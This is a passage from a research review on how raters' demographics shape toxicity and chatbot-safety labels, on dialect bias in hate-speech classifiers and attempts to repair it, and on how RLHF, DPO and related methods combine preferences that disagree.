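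Pei and Jurgens included v_j but not u_i. Their calculation therefore treats 13,036 offensiveness ratings as separate pieces of evidence about groups, although they came from only 262 people. One harsh rater who happens to be Black supplies about 50 high ratings, which then look like 50 signs that Black raters are harsh. Suppose each person supplies m ratings, and personal leanings cause a share ρ of the variation that remains after allowing for the group and the text. The true margin of error for a group gap is then larger by a factor of

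$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 50 ratings per person, the gap of 0.18 between Black and Asian raters stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 7%. If ρ is 20%, the margin of error more than triples, and none of the offensiveness gaps in the table remains significant.

*Who and What?* reanalyses these offensiveness ratings with both terms included. No rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Of the seven effects that remained, five were features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. The other two combined the rater with the text: hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters', and men and women reacted differently to comments that named people. A dataset of hate speech ratings from 1,385 people also showed no clear effect of any rater characteristic alone. However, the method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, so these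 results do not prove that the groups rate alike.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), gender did not significantly predict how people labelled tweets once the regression allowed for differences between raters and between tweets.

A statistically significant difference between groups can still be small, because with enough raters, chance alone would rarely produce even a tiny gap. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) measures how much of the variation in ratings the raters' recorded characteristics explain. Across ten sets of ratings, the share ranged from 0.5% to 10.6%. For offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, it was 2.9%, and the text being rated explained another 29%. Neither explained the remaining 68%, which could reflect personal leanings and chance.

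For comparison, characteristics and attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. Hu and Collier's regressions left out combinations of characteristics, such as race with gender, so they may understate how much demographics can explain.

### Judging chatbot conversations

Studying combinations takes many raters per item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations, from 173 people in the United States and India. For another 350 conversations, they had 123 US raters judge every one and kept the 104 whose work looked careful. In all the conversations, people had tried to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered detailed questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a rater who answered "yes" to any of them was counted as judging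 the conversation unsafe.

In one exchange, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully went along. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A majority vote within each group would have produced opposite labels. The researchers plausibly suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more sensitive to the reply. But they chose this exchange from 350 conversations as an illustration, so the gap may partly reflect chance. When half of all raters flag a conversation, chance alone produces a gap this large between groups of this size about one time in 50.

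Homan and colleagues then used a regression with terms for both the rater and the conversation to analyse the ratings of 252 people on all 1,340 conversations. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. An average for "Asian women" would have hidden both results. The regression had no term for country, though, so part of the South Asian result may reflect a difference between Indian and American raters.

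In the researchers' simpler regression, which leaves out combinations of factors, South Asian raters flagged clearly more than white raters, and East Asian raters clearly less. This suggests that race matters on its own, contrary to the researchers' conclusion that it matters only in combination with other factors. When a regression includes combinations, the coefficient for race describes only a reference case, such as men in the first round of data collection, so a weak coefficient does not mean that race has no effect overall. Adding the combinations also did not change the share of variation explained by the whole model, which stayed at 60%.

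Estimates for very small groups are uncertain. The estimated chance that an Indigenous rater calls a conversation unsafe rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for white raters, but the dataset had only ten Indigenous raters. Among Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education, the estimated effect on unsafe ratings was a factor of 3.1, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 15.7, which includes 1, or no effect.

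Group differences also don't carry over reliably from one task to another. In the DICES regressions, younger raters flagged more conversations (one passage of the paper reports the opposite, but the coefficients and discussion both support this finding). In POPQUORN, people in their early sixties gave the highest offensiveness ratings.

PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues used for their repetition test, records much more about its raters. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked for details including their age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion and command of English. Participants also reported how they used chatbots, rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety, and described in their own words how an AI system should behave. They then held about 8,000 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. Researchers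 can therefore compare people's scores with their stated values and demographics. However, participants wrote their own prompts and rarely scored the same answer, so a gap between groups may reflect what people asked about rather than how they judged the answers.

### From a group average to one rater

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from data about groups. In 1950 the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, apply the idea to raters. Even if white raters are on average more likely than other raters to label African American English (AAE) as toxic, a particular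 white rater may not be.

In the first toxicity study, the group averages reveal little about any one rater. Assuming that raters' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would find the anti-Black posts more offensive than a randomly chosen white rater 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Members of a group also disagree about single items. For example, nearly a third of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. Which group agrees most depends on the measure. In DICES, Latino raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white raters ranked first on two measures of how strongly votes cluster on one answer.

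Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps a model predict individual ratings, using toxicity labels from 5,002 people. The basic model had a separate final layer for each rater. A second version added a layer shared by all members of a group, such as all women, and a third had the same extra layers but assigned raters to groups at random. For women, the three models scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, and using real groups gave no significant advantage for any characteristic. But all three versions had already learned from each rater's own labels, so group membership could add little information.

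A later experiment removed that advantage by also testing the models on raters absent from the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets, including POPQUORN and the smaller part of DICES, for a total of about 148,000 ratings from 2,614 people. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict how a given person would rate a given text. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

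Demographics slightly improved predictions for raters whose other labels were in the training data. Giving the model each rater's identification number improved them much more, and adding demographics to that number brought no further gain. For new raters, demographics made almost no difference.

The researchers found the reason by comparing raters with common and unusual profiles. Demographics helped the model mainly when a rater had a combination of characteristics that nobody else in the test data shared. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, and the model learns her habits rather than those of Hispanic women in general.

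This is strong evidence against using demographics to predict a rater's labels, but weaker evidence that groups do not differ. If demographics explain 3% of the variation, even a perfect model of their effects would barely improve predictions about individual raters.

### When demographics are informative

Demographics seem to matter most when the text is about the raters' own group. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which LGBTQ raters tended to find homophobic content more toxic than other raters did. Orlikowski and colleagues used a general collection of comments in their own test, and they expect information about group membership to help more when the comments concern the groups in question. An overall average can hide such effects because most items in a general dataset are unrelated to any given group.

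Raters' beliefs are more informative when raters disagree about whether something is wrong at all, as with the indirect prejudice in the anti-Black posts. Experience can also lead people who give the same demographic answers to rate differently. Homan and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which people who often saw others targeted by toxic content were less likely to rate posts as toxic.

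Professional experience may matter too. In the smaller part of DICES, a trust and safety expert disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations, and in nearly all of these the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority chose "safe". The experts wrote rating guidelines as part of their job, so they may have applied a stricter standard rather than noticed more problems.

The text usually explains more of the variation in ratings than the raters' recorded characteristics do, as it did in all ten of Hu and Collier's comparisons. Even so, a small difference between groups can change many labels if a developer recruits raters from only one group. Suppose a platform hides comments with an average offensiveness rating of 3 or more. If the POPQUORN gap of 0.29 points is real, a comment that white raters score at 2.8 would stay up with an all-white pool and be hidden with an all-Black one.

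## From biased labels to biased classifiers

A toxicity classifier usually does not receive the writer's race as an input. It can still treat groups differently through a proxy, a feature such as dialect that stands in for group membership. The resulting bias can be larger or smaller than the bias in the labels, depending partly on the threshold for classifying a text as toxic.

### How a threshold enlarges or hides a bias

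Imagine 1,000 harmless posts that all contain a spelling typical of African American English (AAE), and suppose raters labelled 600 of them offensive. To keep things simple, the classifier's only input is whether a post contains this spelling, so it has to give all 1,000 posts the same score s. Its average penalty in training is

$$-0.6\log s - 0.4\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when s is 0.6, the share of these posts that raters labelled offensive. With a threshold of one half, the system flags all 1,000 posts. If raters had labelled only 400 of them offensive, the score would be 0.4 and the system would flag none.

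Suppose raters also labelled as offensive 10% of harmless posts without the spelling. The classifier gives those posts a score of 0.1 and flags none. In the first case, it amplifies a gap of 50 percentage points in the labels to 100 points in the flags. In the second case, a gap of 30 points in the labels disappears from the flags, but the bias remains in the scores. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.35, the system flags every post with the AAE spelling again.

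Real classifiers use many features, so a marker shifts a score but doesn't determine it alone. Suppose the marker adds 1 to the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). One post's score then rises from 0.35 to 0.59, and another's rises from 0.10 to 0.23. At a threshold of 0.5, the marker gets only the first post flagged. The marker therefore does the most harm when a post already contains something doubtful, such as a mild swear word.

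Accurate labels can also produce a biased classifier. Developers often collect training posts by searching for words on a list of hate terms. If 60% of the posts with the AAE spelling in such a sample really are abusive, accurate labels produce the same score of 0.6, and a classifier with no other information flags the harmless 40% too. Biased ratings and skewed sampling can produce the same classifier, which makes it hard to trace its errors back to the raters.

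### Dialect and toxicity labels

The best-known study of this problem, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), examined the Davidson dataset of about 25,000 tweets and the Founta dataset of about 100,000, both labelled by crowd workers. A separate program estimated from the words of each tweet how likely it was to be in African American English (AAE). This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the Davidson data and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta data. No single word explained these two correlations. The correlation with "hateful" in the Founta data was much weaker, at 0.14, and fell to 0.05 when the team left out tweets with a reclaimed racial slur.

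The team then trained a classifier on each dataset. The Davidson classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English, the variety that the program associated with white neighbourhoods. The Founta classifier wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets. In a separate collection of tweets by users who had reported their own race, both classifiers gave tweets by Black users higher scores. The Davidson classifier's average predicted probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for tweets by Black users and 13.5% for tweets by white users. Nobody had labelled those tweets for toxicity, so this difference shows bias only if the two groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues say they assume.

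A high false positive rate does not by itself show that a classifier has amplified the raters' bias, because a model that merely reproduces the labels can have one too. If raters labelled nearly every AAE tweet toxic, a classifier that relies on dialect will agree with them about nearly all AAE tweets and be wrong about the few harmless ones. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, nevertheless take the false positives as evidence of amplification, because the classifiers flagged tweets that even the raters had considered harmless.

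*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) provides figures for comparing how often raters and classifiers flag each dialect. In the Davidson data, raters labelled 98% of African American English (AAE) tweets toxic and 80% of Standard American English tweets, a ratio of about 1.2. BERT, a widely used language model, was trained on these labels and flagged AAE tweets 1.2 times as often as Standard American English tweets. Across four pooled datasets, the ratio was 2.6 in the labels and 2.9 in the classifier's output. Most of the disparity was therefore already in the training data, and the classifier increased it only modestly.

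### What happened when raters knew the dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters would judge tweets differently if they knew more about the author. Three separate groups of crowd workers labelled 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and the third saw the author's likely race, which the team had inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets:

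| What workers saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Text and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop in personal offence was statistically significant only for workers who saw the likely race.

The experiment is good evidence that labels depend on more than the text. It is weaker evidence about why raters over-label AAE, because the two informed groups also received extra instructions stating that certain words, including a reclaimed slur, "are considered harmless in African American English". Some workers may have learned about the dialect, while others may have followed what looked like a rule. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, the task had become partly prescriptive. The researchers who ran the experiment add that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

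The experiment also does not show that the original raters were hostile to Black writers. About three quarters of the workers were white, but in the later toxicity study with 641 raters, Black and white raters did not differ significantly on AAE posts, which fits the explanation that raters lacked context. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they did not measure how much those labels would reduce false positives.

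### The same pattern in five datasets

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They applied the classifiers to tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black or with white neighbourhoods. The table lists the datasets by their creators and gives the share of tweets that each classifier put in the main negative categories:

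| Dataset | Who labelled it | Category | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Hate | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | Crowd workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
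| Founta | Crowd workers | Hate | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| Founta | Crowd workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

White-aligned tweets scored clearly higher in only one category, racism in the Waseem and Hovy data. Most of that dataset's racist examples were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had few examples of anti-Black racism to learn from. Waseem had chosen feminist and anti-racist activists as labellers for their expertise, but their labels did not prevent a gap either.

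The two groups of tweets may really differ in how often they contain abuse, or at least words that raters associate with it. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained a particular word, once for a reclaimed racial slur and once for a sexist insult that people also use casually. Most gaps shrank, and some reversed. For instance, the Davidson classifier labelled 58% of Black-aligned tweets containing the slur as hate speech, compared with 65% of white-aligned ones.

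However, the Davidson and Founta classifiers put almost every tweet with either word in a negative category, whichever group it came from. The groups therefore differed mainly in how often they used the words. The racial slur appeared in 2.25% of Black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and the insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Together, the two words can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of the gap, which is about 14 points for the Davidson classifier and 15 for the Founta classifier. Other vocabulary must account for the rest, and some of it may be innocuous.

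Davidson and colleagues blame both the raters and the way the tweets were collected. The Davidson dataset began with a list of thousands of hate terms, but a few terms common in African American English (AAE) appeared so often on Twitter that AAE was over-represented in the dataset. Their experiment can't separate the two causes because it lacks independent labels for each tweeter's race and for whether each tweet was actually abusive.

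### Classifiers trained on different groups of raters

Researchers can study the raters' influence more directly by keeping the task the same and changing who supplies the labels. *Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) did this for judgements of fairness in moderation. A thousand people each read 20 pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. They gave their own opinion and also guessed what the average American would say. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 21% lower for raters with only a high school education than for raters with a degree. Race and gender had no significant effect on personal opinions.

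The team added an older set of judgements and trained separate classifiers on different groups' answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "unfair" and "not unfair" answers, for which guessing scores 50%:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on non-white raters | Tested on white raters |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white raters | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White raters | 58.4% | 66.5% |

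Classifiers did not usually work best for the group whose answers they were trained on, although the researchers had expected them to learn noticeably different preferences. The classifier trained on white raters predicted non-white raters' answers better than the one trained on non-white raters did. The classifiers trained on Democrats, Republicans and independents all did best on independents.

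Agis Lerner and colleagues suggest that some groups supplied more data or agreed more among themselves. The amount of data doesn't obviously explain the results for age, because the classifier trained on younger raters predicted both age groups better, even though raters aged 38 and over outnumbered younger ones by about five to one.

The choice of labels may also explain the result. Most of the older data contained only guesses about the average American, so the team trained every classifier on such guesses. Since all the groups were trying to predict the same thing, there is little reason to expect a classifier to fit its own group best. The result is therefore weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter when a developer asks raters for their own views.

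The team also combined the group classifiers by majority vote. This ensemble was significantly more accurate than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels for nine of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly less accurate for none. But accuracy improved more for white raters than for non-white raters, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 points. A vote among several models often beats a single model, so the gain may have little to do with demographics.

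### Attempts at repair

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive, so researchers have tried to correct the bias during training. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training, in which one part of the network turns a tweet into a list of numbers and a second part uses them to predict toxicity. A third part, the adversary, uses the same numbers to predict whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE). Training penalises the first part unless the adversary's output stays close to 0.5, which amounts to guessing. If this worked perfectly, the toxicity score could no longer depend on dialect.

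Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared relabelling with two other automatic methods in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. In debiased training, they trained the main classifier alongside a small model that used only dialect, so that the main classifier had less to gain from dialect cues, and then discarded the small model. In filtering, they kept a third of the training tweets, for example those whose labels a classifier found hardest to predict, on the assumption that easy examples are the ones with superficial cues.

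To relabel tweets in African American English (AAE), the researchers had the language model GPT-3 rewrite them in white-aligned English. If raters had labelled the original toxic but a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, the researchers changed the label to harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets.

Halevy and colleagues built an ensemble in which a general classifier first screens every tweet. If it flags a tweet that a dialect program identifies as AAE, a second classifier, specialised in AAE, makes the final decision.

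The table shows how often each classifier flagged AAE tweets that raters had labelled harmless. The starting rates differ because the teams used different models and definitions of AAE.

| Repair | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial training | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Debiased training | Founta | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Filtering (hardest tweets) | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
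| Relabelling | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Ensemble with AAE specialist | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |

Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson data to the test set. Raters had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic and only 49 harmless, so the increase in false positives amounts to about two tweets. But the false positive rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on a separate sample of 20,000 AAE tweets that the team assumed to be harmless. A likelier explanation is that the training data contained too few harmless AAE tweets to learn from. Removing more of the dialect information sharply reduced accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with the raters, so if their labels are biased, successfully correcting the bias should lower it somewhat.

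The ensemble's improvement is based on even fewer tweets. The Founta test set had 17 AAE tweets with a harmless label, so the fall from 22.9% to 18.3% amounts to less than one tweet per run, averaged over ten runs. The specialist also learned from the same labels as the general classifier, and it let through two racist attacks on Black people that the general classifier had caught. When Halevy and colleagues read the 17 AAE tweets that the ensemble classified differently from the raters in one run, they judged that the raters had mislabelled six of them. They conclude that developers still need to relabel the data or collect new data.

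Zhou and colleagues' results support this. They ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by users who had reported their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of Black users' tweets and 7.2% of white users'. Filtering, which had looked promising on AAE, lowered the rates to 11.7% and 6.4% but raised the ratio between them from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling lowered the rates to 10.6% and 6.9%, and the ratio to 1.53.

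However, the GPT-3 rewriting changed more than the dialect. In one published example, it replaced a swear word with "like", so the new label partly reflects milder wording. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. The researchers warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as raters instead.

### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

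Companies now sell moderation as a service, and auditors can usually test these systems only from outside. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API. They found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), and also missed much hate speech that contained no slur.

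Thresholds caused some of these errors. On a dataset of implicit hate speech, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless texts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Yet in random pairs of one hateful and one harmless text, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the hate but also flagged more harmless texts. Google's service had the opposite problem on a set of longer comments, missing 1.8% of toxic comments but flagging 58.4% of harmless ones.

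In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) found a similar effect across languages. They tested five open systems, from a word list to recent guard models (language models trained to detect unsafe text), on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless posts that resemble hate speech. One classifier could barely tell the two apart in any of the 11 languages. Its typical score for a harmless post was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one threshold for all languages, it therefore missed more hate in French and flagged more harmless posts in Portuguese.

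In English, the five systems flagged between 26% and 61% of the harmless posts. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, they were worse than individual native-speaking raters at separating hateful from harmless posts. The guard models were designed to check requests to chatbots, which may have hurt their performance. Two of the three authors work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems.

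Perspective is being withdrawn, and platforms are turning to language models that apply a written policy. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether such models recognise reclaimed slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled 300 posts as reclaimed or derogatory uses of three slurs. The audit compared their majority labels with the output of four moderation systems and four general-purpose models, most of them from 2024. Agreement was poor, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30, and it was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. WildGuard, built mainly to check chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use.

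The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because the raters had to assume that the author belonged to the community, and a post often gives no sign of this. Chance and Chang also say they cannot tell from their results why the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities. Training data, rating practices and how people use the word online are possible causes.

The researchers then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. This improved the results of some models, such as GPT-4o, and worsened those of others, such as Llama 3. Google's ShieldGemma improved the most. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. But the sentence lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of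 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the gain therefore resembles the effect of raising the threshold for flagging a post, and it came with a greater risk of missing real attacks.

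## Combining ratings that disagree

In their audit of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang took a majority vote among members of the affected communities, whereas most developers take one among whichever raters they hired. Suppose ten people judge a post. Seven of them would each call it toxic with probability 0.2, and the other three with probability 0.8. On average, 38% of the votes are "toxic". But "toxic" gets a majority only 9% of the time, while "harmless" gets one 72% of the time and the rest are ties. The stored label therefore usually matches the view of the seven, and it doesn't show that the other three saw the post differently.

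### Majority votes and averages

A classifier trained on many such posts, with ties stored as "harmless", gives them a score of about 0.09. If the developer stores the average vote instead, which researchers call a soft label, the score is 0.38. At a threshold of 0.35, only the classifier trained on soft labels flags the posts. At a threshold of 0.5, neither does, so soft labels preserve the minority's view in the score but may not change the decision.

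Like a Bradley-Terry reward, a soft label doesn't show whether all the raters are undecided or two groups disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) argues that a developer who has to settle a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, not just how many.

Majority labels can contradict each other even when every rater is consistent. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes two sentences with similar content, only one of which is labelled hate speech by majority vote. This can happen when different raters label the two sentences.

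### Two winners from the same votes

Preference training has its own way of combining raters' judgements. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins a comparison:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

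A majority of raters can prefer A to each of its rivals even though B has the highest average rating. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example of this with five people and three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive.

Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary preference learning follows this rule when the data has "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

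The key step is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b. Training adjusts each reward until the penalty stops falling, which happens when

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of rivals the reward model predicts a will beat, and the right side is the number a beats on average in the data. Since the left side rises with r(a), the answer with the higher average win rate must get the higher reward.

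In the example, the fitted rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. If the language model gave all three answers equally often before training, training with β = 0.1 makes it give B about 95% of the time.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Changing the procedure can change the winner. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many developers first keep only the majority label for each pair. Training then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat (the Copeland rule), and A wins.

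*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority if only one person rates each pair of answers. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, so an answer that beats all its rivals also has the highest average win rate. But the "majority" for each pair is then one person, who in this example has a 40% chance of preferring B to A.

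Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) explain in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that DPO follows the same ranking only if the old model gives all the answers equally often. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of B against A by only 1.36, so if A was twice as common as B to begin with, it stays more common. They also prove that DPO breaks two rules about adding a rater that a standard probabilistic version of Borda obeys. One is that a new rater who puts an answer first should not make that answer less likely.

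### Whether the Borda winner is a bad result

There is some case for B, since no rater puts it last, while 40% put A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable answers, and the usual complaint is that these can be bland.

Which answer benefits raters more on average depends on how strongly each group prefers its choice. If 60% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, B is better on average, by 0.94 to 0.60. If the larger group instead values B at only 0.1, and the smaller group values A at 0.8, A is better, by 0.92 to 0.46. Each group's ranking is the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

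Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it gains users 1.2 points on average. But four out of five comparisons favour the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help here, although the researchers warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

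The Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the 60% who favour A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Raters who know how a developer will use their choices therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of all comparisons against those of any other model, rather than scoring answers one by one. Without a penalty for moving away from the old model, it always gives A in the example. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, no answer beats both of the others, and Nash learning gives each one a third of the time.

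*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average benefit when each rater supplies one comparison. RLHF's guarantee is weaker, and disappears if the compared pairs are not drawn independently. But a good guarantee for average benefit does not protect a minority. In the example, Nash learning always gives the answer that 40% of raters like least. Holliday and colleagues also show that if the penalty for moving is too small, raising an answer in a rater's ranking can make Nash learning give it less often.

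More informative data would help any of these methods. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell whether an even split comes from indifference or from two opposed groups. A developer can use this result only if the dataset records which choices came from the same rater.

### Predicting each rater separately

A developer can also postpone aggregation, for example by using a multi-annotator model, which has a separate final layer, or "head", for each rater, as in Orlikowski and colleagues' toxicity test. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that this design matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. The spread of the heads' predictions also tracked real disagreement better than the usual estimates of model uncertainty. However, a platform that takes the majority of the predicted votes can still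 overrule the same minority.

Using a separate head for each rater takes a lot of compute when there are thousands of raters. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters who tend to agree and models each group. This method predicted labels better than a majority-vote model or separate models for each rater, and it used less compute than the separate models.

Jury learning has the developer choose explicitly whose ratings count. Gordon and colleagues trained a model on toxicity ratings from more than 11,000 people. It predicts the score, from 0 to 4, that a particular rater would give a comment, using representations of the comment, the rater and the rater's groups. The developer then allocates the 12 seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men. The system draws raters to fill those seats, predicts their scores for a new comment and averages them. It repeats this 100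 times and takes the median of the averages.

For the post at the start of this section, a jury with six seats for each of the two groups would be expected to cast 50% of its votes for "toxic". If the smaller group had nine of the twelve seats, the expected share would be 65%.

Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. A version given only the raters' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from learning individual habits. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

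The team then asked 18 content moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of their designs. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters. The juries' verdicts differed from the ordinary classifier's on 13.6% of comments, and raters disagreed more than usual on those comments. But the two systems also used different models, and jury learning predicted better even when the jury consisted of the comment's actual raters, so some of the changed verdicts may come from better predictions rather than more diverse juries. Running jury learning with the dataset's original mix of raters would separate the two effects.

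### Rewards that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, it estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the probability that a beats b is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

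where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64% of the time. The model can therefore express that an answer is better on average but divisive.

They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons asked which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The reward model was not told which question the rater had answered. The researchers then measured how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies:

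| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (categories), mean reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categories), cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An answer's cautious score is the reward it exceeds in 99% of the estimated distribution. The improvement came entirely from this score, since the distributional model's mean did worse than the ordinary model.

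The hidden difference in this test was in the question raters answered, not in the raters themselves, so the test is only indirect evidence that the method would help when social groups disagree. The cautious score also gives a small share of strong objectors a near-veto, which is useful for dangerous requests but could suppress an answer that most people want.

### Protecting the worst-off group

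*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for the language model π that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$
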